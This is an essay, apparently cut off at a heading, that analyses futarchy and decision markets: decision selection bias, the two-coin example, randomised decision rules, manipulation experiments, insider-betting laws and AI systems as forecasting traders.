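Rich people could place larger bets than anyone else. Hanson replies that this is not like having more votes in an opinion poll, because the rich lose money whenever they bet without knowing more than other traders. That is true of rich people who are mistaken, but it doesn't address those who can pay for better research and so collect most of the profits, some of which come from the public subsidy. Hanson adds that the government could limit how much money each person brings to the market. But he also argues that even Bill Gates, then the richest person alive, could not move a price far if other wealthy traders were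 sure he was wrong, and a limit would also reduce how much those traders could bet against him.

Military decisions need secrecy, and these markets are public. Traders could approve a private system for the armed forces, perhaps a market open only to people with security clearance. That market might estimate the chances of deterring or winning a war. The public could still overrule a particular decision, but potential enemies would see it happen. This system would protect secrets, but most traders would be judging plans they had never seen, so in practice the generals would have about as much freedom as they do now.

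Long bets tie up money. If the measure covers twenty years, a trader who turns $62 into $70 has earned about 0.6% a year, which is worse than a savings account. Hanson told a reader of Overcoming Bias that he prefers people to bet assets that grow in value, such as index funds. The trader would stake 62 fund shares and receive 70, earning her 0.6% on top of the fund's own return. This solves the problem for anyone who would have held the fund anyway, but 0.6% a year is still a small reward for careful research and considerable risk. In practice, she would hope to sell early.

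Hanson thinks redistribution is the hardest problem, and he has no settled answer. For example, an organisation might aim to maximise the total invested in it, which is $100 so far. If someone offers $1 more in exchange for 60% of the ownership, the total rises to $101 and traders approve, unless the deal scares off other investors. Readers of his blog suggested a better measure, such as the return to current owners, but he replied that traders could still approve transfers from some of those owners to others. A national measure that takes the square root of each social group's income would discourage taking from a poor group to enrich a richer one, but it wouldn't penalise a law that took one family's land and gave it to another family in the same group.

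### Smaller places to start

Hanson would start with simulations and laboratory experiments, move on to companies and then government agencies, and consider changing a country's constitution only after those trials had gone well.

His example for companies is whether to dismiss the chief executive. He thinks boards tend to wait too long, partly because chief executives often choose their own directors. An imaginary firm, OldTek, opens two markets in its own shares, "goes" and "stays". The exchange cancels trades in the "goes" market if the chief executive is still there at the end of the quarter, and trades in the "stays" market if he has left by then. If buyers offer $54 a share in the "goes" market while sellers ask only $50 in the "stays" market, traders think the firm would be worth more without him. OldTek could treat this as advice, or its charter could require the board to dismiss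 him if buyers' offers in the "goes" market stay above sellers' offers in the "stays" market for 90% of the quarter's last week.

A junior employee who knows how badly things are going could buy anonymously in the "goes" market without risking her job. The chief executive could trade too, but only under his own name and with his pay made public, so that others could allow for his motives. Getting a board to agree to this would be difficult, but it is otherwise a much easier case than a national law. The share price already exists, so nobody has to write a formula. Bets settle within months, and replacing the chief executive may change the price by far more than ordinary noise.

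For central banks, Hanson would run three markets every week on the ten-year formula of growth, unemployment and inflation: one for a one-unit rise in interest rates, one for a cut, and one for no change. If the price in the market for a rise or a cut is consistently above the price for no change, the bank makes that change. The exchange cancels the trades in the two markets whose conditions were not met. Officials would publish the economic information they now receive in private, and experts would have to persuade traders instead of a committee. The Market Monetarist (2012), a blog on monetary policy, also proposed replacing committee votes with futarchy and argued that this would make the process significantly more transparent.

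Monetary policy suits the method in one respect, because economists largely agree on which statistics show a good outcome and argue mostly about how to achieve it. But a small rate rise that the bank could reverse the following week would barely affect ten years of data, so the three prices might be almost identical. Traders could probably judge a lasting rule for setting interest rates more easily than a single change, just as they could judge a general policy on stadiums more easily than one stadium.

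## Making prices show what a policy would cause

In the housing example, contracts conditional on the law on flats passing traded at $0.62, and those conditional on it failing traded at $0.58. That gap is a reason to pass the law only if the law would cause it. If countries tend to pass such laws when their economies are doing well, traders will pay more for the contracts conditional on passing even if new flats have no effect.

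The same problem arises in ordinary statistics. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, points out that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself makes little difference. A conditional price likewise estimates how things will go in the cases where a policy is chosen, which may differ from what choosing the policy would cause.

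Dynomight's example about a chief executive also applies to OldTek. Suppose any replacement would be slightly better than the current chief executive, so firing him would raise the share price a little. But traders have heard a rumour that the chairwoman wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may then wreck the company to destroy the value of his shares. Traders will therefore bid less in the "goes" market than in the "stays" market, even though they all think he should go.

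### How critics found the problem

Hanson calls this kind of error "decision selection bias" and says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999, the year he published "Decision Markets". Most later critics found it independently. Dynomight wrote about it in 2022 and again, more forcefully, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025, and has since credited earlier posts by Anders_H (2015), Abram Demski (2017) and Lizka (2021).

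*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post by Anders_H, gives an example in which voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and want to know which of them is less likely to get an American city bombed by North Korea. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and in each one the choice of president has no effect on whether North Korea attacks. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of the seven and attacks in two of those four, so the risk is 2/7 whoever wins. If the market doesn't influence the election, Clinton wins in three scenarios and Bush in four, and each group includes one attack. A market on the two candidates would therefore show a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush. Voters who followed it would elect Bush to make themselves safer, but the risk would still be 2/7.

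The prices differ because Clinton wins half the time if Kim stays in power but only a third of the time if he falls. One remedy is to run separate markets for each case. The risk is 1/2 under either candidate if Kim stays and zero if he falls. Since he has a 4/7 chance of staying, the overall risk is 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 under either candidate. But this method needs a market for every combination of outside causes. Ten yes-or-no causes would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and traders would first have to agree on what the causes were.

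Anders_H preferred another remedy, committing absolutely to letting the market choose the president. Kim's survival could then affect who won only through the prices. Some readers replied that Hanson's proposal already worked this way. A binding market solves the problem of OldTek's chairwoman, because she no longer makes the decision, but it doesn't solve the problem of facts that come to light between the trade and the decision.

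### The two coins

Suppose a market is used to choose between two coins, and everyone wants heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. The coin with the higher price is then flipped, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back.

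Before the reveal, a buyer should be willing to pay almost $1 for a coin B contract, even though coin A is slightly better and one might expect prices of 60 cents for A and 59 for B. She is very unlikely to lose money. If coin B turns out always to land heads, the price of its contracts will rise to $1, the organiser will flip it, and she will be paid. If it turns out always to land tails, the price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A, and she will get a refund.

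She should pay a little less if the market might pick the wrong coin even after the reveal. If the chance of that is *a*, whichever kind of coin B is, its early price should be

0.59(1 − a) / (0.59(1 − a) + 0.41a).

The top line is the chance that coin B gets chosen and always lands heads, and the bottom line is the chance that it gets chosen.

| Chance that the market picks the wrong coin | Early price of coin B |
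|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 |
| 5% | $0.96 |
| 14% | $0.90 |
| 50% | $0.59 |

The price is unbiased only in the last row, where learning the truth about coin B has no effect on the choice.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market to see what people would do. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90%. Under the formula, that is the right price for someone who sees a 14% chance of a wrong choice. Another user added derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the gap, but it remained. The traders evidently understood the incentives, and Dynomight had predicted their behavior.

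The newsletter still called the example too artificial to be a fundamental flaw, and compared it to gerrymandering, which republics have to guard against but survive. It listed three unusual features: everyone knows the exact odds, the organiser reveals the truth about one option before trading ends, and the market alone decides. The first is unrealistic. But the second is fairly common in government, since statistics offices publish figures on fixed dates and courts announce when they will rule, and the third is what futarchy proposes.

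A second Manifold experiment went better for futarchy. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the site's traders. He secretly chose each of his moves first, and the traders then chose theirs through a decision market. The traders won 4–3, which is only mildly encouraging because someone choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

Bailey's market also did less harm than its early price of 90 cents suggests, because that price would mislead only someone who acted on it before trading ended. Anyone who waits until then will flip coin B if it always lands heads and coin A otherwise, and will get heads 59% + 41% × 60% = 84% of the time.

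### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that prices in the two-coin case are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He argued that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then information comes out, and then that information affects the decision. A well-designed market can avoid this sequence. In a 2006 paper, he had proposed allowing people who know what the decision-makers know to trade, so that their information is already in the price. He had also proposed that the organisers announce the time of the decision just before they make it, so that traders needn't worry about what might come out in between.

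Dynomight had already prepared a variant in which nobody can announce when the decision will come. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, he ends trading and flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, he reveals what kind of coin B is, and on any other number he does nothing. The decision and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the decision comes first while coin B is ahead, a buyer of coin B has a 59% chance of being paid. If the reveal comes first, she gets either $1 or a refund. Her contract has a 79.5% chance of not being refunded and a 59% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents.

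Coin A is still worth 60 cents, so the market picks coin B when nobody knows anything about it, and this time the bias lasts until the decision. With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. By the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of being the always-heads kind would trade above 60 cents, and the organiser would flip it instead of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

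Hanson accepted that this variant is biased too, and proposed dividing the one open-ended decision into many short ones. Just before each moment when a decision might be made, traders would choose between coin A, coin B and waiting. A contract on coin B would count only if the organiser flipped it that day. A later reveal would no longer protect the buyer, because it would lead to a flip on some other day, so the contract would be worth 59 cents. Waiting, if it is really possible, would be worth about 84 cents because the truth about coin B will come out eventually, so traders would choose to wait.

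This works for the coins. It is harder for a government, which would have to run a new market whenever news might arrive. Each of these markets would probably end in a refund, so traders would have little reason to do any research. Hanson's test for national laws is also biased, because it averages prices over two consecutive weeks. Traders in the first week know that they will get their money back if news in the second week stops the law, so they will pay somewhat too much for the "adopted" contract. A shorter period would reduce this bias but make it cheaper to manipulate the price.

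Before writing this reply, Hanson had argued with Dynomight in the comments on the June post, where Dynomight asked several times whether he was claiming that prices converge on what an action would cause. Hanson answered that they converge on whichever estimate wins bets against the others, and that this is the estimate to use for decisions. The coins with random timing are a counterexample, because the organiser needs the estimate of 59 cents for coin B, but a trader who acts on it by selling at 70 will lose money on average. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* gives a better defence, since it admits the bias and tries to remove it.

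### Could a different payout help?

Dynomight also claimed to prove that no change to the payouts can solve the problem. Suppose the payout can depend in any way on what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome, except that the organiser refunds the bet if the final price is below 50 cents. Two traders both think the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads if the price ends above 50 cents. If the price ends below 50 cents, one thinks the coin would have had a 40% chance of landing heads, and the other thinks 10%. They disagree only about cases where the coin won't be flipped, so their expected payoffs are the same under any formula and they will make the same bids.

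The proof is correct, but it applies to traders who don't yet know whether the final price will be above or below 50 cents. A moment before trading ends, they mostly know, and the cases they disagree about have nearly disappeared. So the theorem doesn't rule out Hanson's remedy, which relies on prices set just before the decision. The proof also assumes a fixed threshold. If an option below the threshold still had some chance of being chosen, the two traders' expected payoffs would differ.

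A commenter on Dynomight's post illustrated a related point with cancer treatments. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a scan will show that amputating the left leg is the best option. Bets on amputation carry little risk for now, because the exchange will almost certainly refund them, so their price is weak evidence of what amputation would do. But if amputation were about to win, anyone who thought it useless would sell. The commenter concluded that one can't trust the prices of unlikely options, but that this argument gives no reason to distrust the market's top choice. That seems right if no more information will arrive before the decision, but in the variant with random timing, more may arrive, and the top choice is wrong.

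Dynomight would like to see more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh sceptically. This is reasonable when markets are advisory, but futarchy makes their prices binding, so nobody would weigh them against other evidence.

### Traders who gain by steering the choice

The traders described so far bid honestly, given how the bets pay. But a trader may also want to change which option wins, because she can profit only from what she knows about the winner. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a manager who must hire one of two developers.

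The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B, the exchange cancels the bets on A, and she earns nothing for correcting A's price. She expects to earn more by also claiming that B has only a 65% chance. The manager then hires A, and nobody tests what she said about B. If the market pays $10,000 times the reduction in the squared error of the forecast, she expects to make $100. The manager ends up with a developer who is 10 percentage points less likely to finish on time.

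Othman and Sandholm proved that no way of scoring forecasts prevents this in general when the option with the best forecast always wins. Chen and colleagues extended the result, showing that honest forecasting can be strictly the best strategy only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. Their proof is close to Dynomight's. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report, so the scoring cannot give them a reason to make different forecasts.

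They also found a method that works, in which the decision-maker chooses partly at random and divides each payment by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the manager decides 1% of cases by flipping a coin between the two developers. The one with the worse forecast then gets hired 0.5% of the time, so payments on that developer have to be 200 times as large. If the expert is honest, she has a 0.5% chance of earning 200 × $100, which is worth $100 on average. If she lies about B, the manager almost certainly hires A, which still earns her about $100 on average. But there is a 0.5% chance that the manager hires B, and her false forecast then costs her 200 times the usual penalty. That penalty averages $225, which leaves her $125 worse off than if she had stayed away and $225 worse off than if she had been honest.

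The expert in this model considers one forecast at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead other traders early on and profit from their mistakes later, as can happen in an ordinary prediction market.

The multiplied payments also remove decision selection bias. In the two-coin case, someone who buys coin B early now faces a loss even if it turns out to be the always-tails kind, because the organiser will still flip it 0.5% of the time and she will then lose 200 times her stake. On average, her losses on that kind of coin count in full, so she should pay only 59 cents. Random choice without the multiplier would barely help, since putting *a* = 0.5% into the earlier formula gives a price of $0.997.

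### What random decisions cost

A country that decided 1,000 questions this way would expect to go against the market about five times. That may be acceptable when the options are nearly equal or a mistake is easy to reverse, but much less so when one of the options is a war. Chen and colleagues doubt that people would keep their promise even in ordinary cases, and say that a manager who deliberately risks hiring the slower developer "is simply not credible". If the coin picked a bad law, a legislature would be under great pressure to ignore it. If traders expected that, they would assume the disfavoured option had no chance, and the incentive to lie would return.

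The sponsor must also be able to cover large losses. In the last section, a market maker with b = 100,000 could lose at most $69,000. If the sponsor multiplies its payments by 200, that limit rises to about $14 million. The limit rises further as random decisions become rarer. If the coin decides 0.1% of cases, the multiplier is 2,000. Chen and colleagues proved that the worst possible loss grows without limit as an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero.

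An insurer could take on most of that risk. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes how to pass it to a third party that doesn't mind risk. A loss of $14 million that happens 0.5% of the time costs about $70,000 on average, so a fair premium would be close to the original limit. The organisers can replace scored forecasts with traded contracts, which would suit futarchy better. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that, with the right payments, a participant in such a market expects to earn the same as in a set of separate prediction markets, one for each option.

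### Choosing without chance

Several researchers have looked for ways to keep people honest when the decision-maker always picks the best option. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked what a decision-maker can learn from an expert whose recommendation she always follows. She can reward him for naming the best option and honestly estimating its value, but she can't also get him to predict other details of the outcome without weakening his reason to recommend well. The payments that work amount to giving or selling him shares in the project, so that he gains most by recommending the option that will make them most valuable.

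These shares suit a consultant better than a national market. An expert who can bet against the project might profit by recommending a bad option, so the method must ban such bets. But Hanson's exchange needs those bets, because people who think a price is too high must be able to sell.

Another approach makes forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters predict the result of every option, and the decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast from any of them. The scores always add up to the same total, so one forecaster gains only what another loses. In equilibrium, each expects a score of zero whichever option wins, so nobody has a reason to steer the choice. The expert in the hiring example would gain nothing by getting A hired if a rival also knew that A's chance was 70%. But people set up betting markets largely because traders know different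 things, and a trader with private information may have no rival who knows the same thing.

A third possibility is to pay for forecasts of something that will be observed whatever the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) considers a company choosing between product lines about which it has rough information of its own. Experts forecast a proxy for the result, and the company pays them according to the proxy. No bets are cancelled, so the company can always pick the option that looks best. For the law on flats, the government might commission a study and keep it sealed while people bet on its findings, then publish it whether or not the law passed. This would remove the selection problem, but it would reward traders for predicting the study's findings, including any mistakes.

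### The bronze bull

In January 2026, Rasmont argued in *Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* that traders can create decision selection bias themselves, without a trick coin or an official with secret motives. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull is a waste of money. But if traders believe a country approves such things only when its economy is strong, they will see approval as a sign of good times, and the market may approve the bull for that reason.

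Rasmont's model can be restated using the welfare measure. Suppose the measure will end at 0.70 in good times and 0.50 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers it by 0.01 in either case. If the market approves the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, the "adopted" contract is worth 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.65, and the "rejected" contract is worth 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54. The "adopted" contract is worth 0.11 more even though the bull does harm. The same effect could cause a useful bailout to be rejected, because passing one would suggest that a crisis was coming.

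Rasmont thinks that traders would sustain such beliefs because they profit from them. A trader who learns that times will be bad normally has to bet in both markets, and gets one of those bets refunded. If everyone believes that bulls are rejected in bad times, she can put all her money into the "rejected" market instead. Rasmont calls futarchy parasitic because traders make these profits while the country pays for the bull.

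The weak point in Rasmont's model is the 80%, because the model assumes that approval goes with good times and doesn't derive this from how people trade. Just before the decision, traders can see both prices, so they already know whether the bull is about to be approved and learn nothing new from its approval. If they know that times are good, the contracts should trade at 0.69 with the bull and 0.70 without it. If they don't know whether times are good, the prices should be 0.59 and 0.60. In both cases the market rejects the bull.

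Part of the argument survives this objection. If everyone expects the bull to pass and believes a rejection would mean somebody had discovered a coming slump, they will bid too little for the "rejected" contract. Those bets will be refunded, so the mistake costs them nothing. A sceptic could profit by buying "rejected" contracts until the bull failed, but she would need enough money to change the decision and confidence that the sellers didn't know something she didn't. The mistaken belief could therefore last if most traders are small or unsure of themselves. It is hard to say how often this would happen. Rasmont's main evidence is that traders in an internal market at Ford overpriced car features that had little appeal, possibly because they assumed that any feature the managers chose to test must be better than it looked. Rasmont admits that this evidence is circumstantial.

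### Can random decisions rescue the market?

Rasmont considers two kinds of randomisation and rejects both. If a coin flip decides 5% of proposals and all bets pay as usual, the bull's lead falls only from 0.11 to 0.104. If the exchange instead settles only the bets on proposals decided by the coin and refunds the rest, prices should reflect what the policy would cause. But a contractor who wants a government contract can then cheaply bid up his own price, because the exchange will almost always return his money. If 1% of decisions are random and officials follow the price in 80% of the others, Rasmont calculates that the contractor could risk nearly 160 times the contract's value and still expect to profit.

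Rasmont concludes that no system of payouts can both reward people for knowing what a policy would cause and let the government act on what they reveal. Chen and colleagues' theorem contradicts this, at least for traders who are paid only by the market. Their system pays out on bets about whichever option is chosen, and the multiplier makes up for how rarely the disfavoured option is chosen. A contractor who inflated his own price would win the contract 99.5% of the time, and each time he won he would take an ordinary loss on his bets.

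Rasmont's objection about money still applies. A trader who wants to correct the price of the disfavoured option must be able to cover 200 times her stake, so a $62 bet requires $12,400. She will almost always get the money back, but she can't use any of it in the meantime.

One reader of the essay proposed "lottery collateral" to get round this. A company would sell claims that pay $1 only if the random draw selects the disfavoured option, which happens 0.5% of the time, so a fair price is half a cent. The trader could then buy 12,400 claims for $62 and use them to buy 20,000 contracts at $0.62 each. If the draw selects that option and the measure ends at 0.70, she receives $14,000. Her average profit is still $8, the same as on an ordinary $62 bet. But she loses her $62, with no refund, in 199 cases out of 200, so she would have to trade in hundreds of markets before she could count on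 profiting from what she knows.

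## Protecting the market from manipulation, insiders and thin trading

The payments that Chen and colleagues designed keep a trader honest only if she stands to gain nothing from the decision except through her bets. A property developer who would make $5 million from the law on flats has another reason to trade. So does an official who already knows what the government will do, or who can influence how the policy turns out. Both can do more damage when few other people are trading.

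### Buying a decision

Suppose the law would have no effect on national welfare, so contracts in both markets are worth $0.58, and the law passes only if the "adopted" price leads by at least $0.02. The developer then has to keep that price at $0.60. He expects to lose $0.02 on every contract he buys, and anyone who knows the true value expects to gain that $0.02 by selling to him.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a market in which other traders don't know what price a manipulator is aiming for. They allow for the push they expect on average, so that expected push doesn't affect the price. More uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so gives people more reason to become informed.

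This defence requires the informed traders to have enough money. The attack pays if

private gain > (price held − true value) × contracts bought.

The developer profits unless he has to buy more than 250 million contracts ($5 million / $0.02). A seller must put up 40 cents for each contract, so stopping him takes $100 million. The sellers would share a profit of $5 million, or 5%, and might wait years for it. If they can raise only $20 million, they can sell him 50 million contracts, and he loses $1 million to gain $5 million. If the law fails, the exchange refunds his bets, so he loses little more than the temporary use of his money.

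The automated market maker offers almost no protection against manipulation. A manipulator would spend roughly $4,900 to raise its price to $0.60, but he expects to lose only $83 of that because the contracts he receives are worth the rest.

He could also sell "rejected" contracts until their price fell to $0.56. If the law then passed, the exchange would refund those bets and the manipulation would cost him nothing. Deciding a few cases at random, with multiplied payments, would make the manipulation costly again, which is another reason to use that method.

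### Trials with deliberate manipulators

In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in the laboratory. People traded an asset with three possible values. Half of them were told one of the two wrong values and the rest were told the other, so together they knew the right one. In some sessions, certain traders also received a bonus based on the median price, which gave them a reason to push prices up. They failed because the other traders knew which way they were biased and allowed for it.

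Porter later helped run an experiment that gave the manipulator more money and no reason to fear losses. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), eight people traded an asset worth either 100 or 0. Each trader had a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Without a manipulator, average prices correlated at 0.69 with the best estimate from all eight clues, or at 0.59 when the traders had more cash. In another session, most rounds included a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of the money. The experimenters paid this person only for misleading observers who used the market to make forecasts. The correlation fell to 0.02.

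The experimenters deliberately favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the developer's position is more like the manipulator's in this experiment than in the earlier one, because he cares much more about the law than about his bets. Deck and colleagues found that unfilled offers to buy and sell were still informative. Officials could look at those as well as the prices, although manipulators would presumably then start placing misleading offers.

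The best field evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025). For each of 817 markets on Manifold, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the first two groups. The gap would have disappeared if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups |
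|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Busier markets recovered faster. In a week, the gap shrank by 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster when another forecasting site, Metaculus, had the same question, presumably because traders could check its estimate. Results were broadly similar in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars.

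These markets were very small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A market on a national law should attract more attention. But if it were equally quiet, a 5-cent push would still be raising the price by more than 3 cents after two weeks, enough to pass Hanson's two-week test with a required lead of 2 cents. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly. They think the effects of their bets lasted partly because a small price change looks plausible, and other traders take it as a sign that someone knows something they don't.

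Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a large market, but a simulation suggests how much money an attack might take. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) modelled 100 traders and one "whale", a very rich trader who overvalued the contract by 10 cents and never changed his mind. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Prices recovered more slowly when the other traders relied heavily on the market price to form their own opinions.

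Futarchy could go wrong with much less than the 40% figure. In the model, the price settles at an average of the traders' valuations, weighted by their money, so the error in the price is the whale's share of the money times his own error. A whale with 20% of the money who is wrong by 10 cents moves the price by 2 cents, which could be enough to pass a law. A manipulator can also exaggerate his valuation. If the developer traded as though the measure were certain to end at 1, he would need only about 5% of the money, although the formula is an approximation and may not hold for a trader that extreme. The model also leaves out any gain from outside the market, which is the developer's whole reason for trading.

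A cap on each person's stake would stop wealthy traders from dominating the market. PredictIt, an American political betting site, limited each trader to $3,500 per market in 2025, while Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, has no binding cap. But people can easily evade a cap if they can open many accounts, as fake accounts in a trial at the blockchain organisation Optimism showed.

Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody is manipulating the market. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who suspected manipulation trusted prices less and chose worse policies. A rule that bound officials to follow prices would stop them from ignoring good prices out of suspicion, but it would also make them follow manipulated ones.

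### Insiders

In April 2026, prosecutors charged a special forces soldier who had taken part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with using inside information to win $400,000 on Polymarket. The New Republic's *Democrats Have a Plan to Ban Federal Officials From Prediction Markets* also describes President Trump's teleprompter operator, who made more than $100,000 betting on the president's speeches on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. He had to give up his winnings and pay a $65,000 fine. Well-timed bets preceded the strikes on Iran in 2026, but timing alone doesn't prove that a trader had inside information.

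Insiders are the most useful traders for forecasting. If an official has read an unpublished study showing that the law on flats would fail, her bets move the price to reflect that finding before the decision. Hanson's remedy for decision selection bias also depends on letting insiders like her trade.

But insiders make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a contract is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, and one trader in ten knows which. The insiders buy only when it will pay and sell only when it won't, so a market maker must sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 to break even. A trader who knows only a little may lose all her profit to this 10-cent spread. So although insiders' trades add information to the price, they also discourage other people from contributing what they know.

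They also have a reason to misuse their positions. An official gains by delaying a report until they have finished buying. An official who trades before a military operation may warn its target, since anyone can see a sudden jump in the price. Someone who can affect the result could bet on failure and then bring it about. A civil servant who held a million contracts, each paying 1 minus the welfare measure in dollars, would gain $10,000 for every 0.01 the measure fell.

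Hardly anyone could move a national measure that far, but the manager of one large project may noticeably affect the regional measures that Hanson would use for ordinary decisions. A manager who could secretly bet on delays would be a serious problem even if the market forecast the delays perfectly.

### Laws on insider betting

Most of the American proposals would either ban certain people from trading or ban contracts on certain subjects. *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reviews developments up to August. *Senate Passes Bill To Ban Death-Linked Prediction Markets* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the Senate vote in November, and Truthout's *Democrats Seek to Ban Congress, President From Betting in Prediction Markets* covers a House bill that followed the midterm elections.

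| Measure | Main effect | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Senate rule | Bars senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets | In force since 30 April 2026 |
| Federal rule on event contracts | Addresses which contracts are against the public interest | Proposed in June 2026 |
| House defence bill | Requires rules against military and defence staff trading on inside information | Passed by the House by August 2026 |
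| Ban on death-linked contracts | Prohibits trading on war and assassination | Passed by the Senate in November 2026 |
| Bill by Jason Crow and Mike Levin | Bars the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from all such trading | Introduced after the November elections |

Some of the other bills could outlaw decision markets altogether. One would prohibit regulated exchanges from listing contracts about the conduct of government at any level. Another would ban contracts on actions by the federal executive, legislature or courts, except those used to hedge commercial risks. A contract conditional on Congress passing a housing law would probably fall under both. A national futarchy would need its own exemption, with rules on who may trade and what they must disclose.

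Bans also have limited reach. The Congressional Research Service notes that most proposed bans on particular subjects would apply only to exchanges registered in the United States. Some bills would penalise traders too, but officials would struggle to find people who use an offshore exchange.

### Too few traders

Most political contracts are expensive to trade. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found in February 2026 that the spread between buying and selling prices exceeded 20% in most of them. On a contract worth 60 cents, a 20% spread is 12 cents. Hanson's test requires a lead of at least twice the spread, so the law on flats would need to raise the welfare measure by 0.24 instead of 0.02, which almost no law could do. Lowering the threshold would let more good laws pass, but it would also pass more laws whose lead came from noise or from the developer.

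More money does not guarantee better forecasts. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang compared political markets during the 2024 American election campaign and found that PredictIt, which tightly limited how much each person could bet, was right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket.

The three sites listed different contracts, however, so the ranking may be a poor measure of their traders' accuracy. Suppose an exchange's traders always predict safe seats correctly and predict close races correctly half the time. They will be right 90% of the time if the exchange lists 80 safe seats and 20 close races, but only 60% of the time if it lists 20 safe seats and 80 close races. A fair comparison needs the same questions on each site, asked at the same time.

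It would be harder to attract traders to futarchy markets than to these exchanges. Elections are exciting and bets on them settle within months, while a bet on national welfare could take twenty years to settle and often ends in a refund. The subsidies described earlier would help, but traders would still have to read the proposals, most of which are dull.

### AI systems as traders

AI systems could do much of that reading. A person who expects to make 80 cents on an unlikely proposal won't spend an afternoon studying it, but an AI system might study it for less than 80 cents. It could also follow thousands of proposals at once and update its bets whenever news arrived.

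The quality of AI forecasts may no longer be the main obstacle. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on its ForecastBench test had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026. Models have improved since that test, so people may have little lead left. However, such tests use questions whose answers eventually become known, while the effect of a policy is never fully known.

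When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on Manifold, programs designed to exploit pricing errors already did a large share of the trading, but the artificial price changes still lasted for weeks. Those programs were not necessarily good forecasters, and the profits available were tiny. A program that forecast better would still need enough money to bet against a manipulator.

If many traders use similar models, the market will contain less information than if the same number of traders worked independently. Suppose each of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by 10 cents. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by 1 cent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average will be wrong by about 7 cents, and adding another thousand forecasters will barely help.

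Some errors shared by traders' models don't affect the decision. If the models all overestimate how well the economy will do, they might overvalue the "adopted" and "rejected" contracts equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. A shared mistake about housing policy would affect the gap directly. Traders whose models made similar predictions would also have little reason to bet against one another, so the market could stay thin despite having many participants.

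A manipulator could also target popular models. The developer could try different wordings of his proposal on a widely used model until he found one that it overrated. If half the traders relied on that model, they would use their own money to buy the contracts he would otherwise have to buy himself. The market would be safer if its subsidies attracted people with independent information, such as local builders and planners, and not just more copies of the same model.

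### Who guards the proposals?

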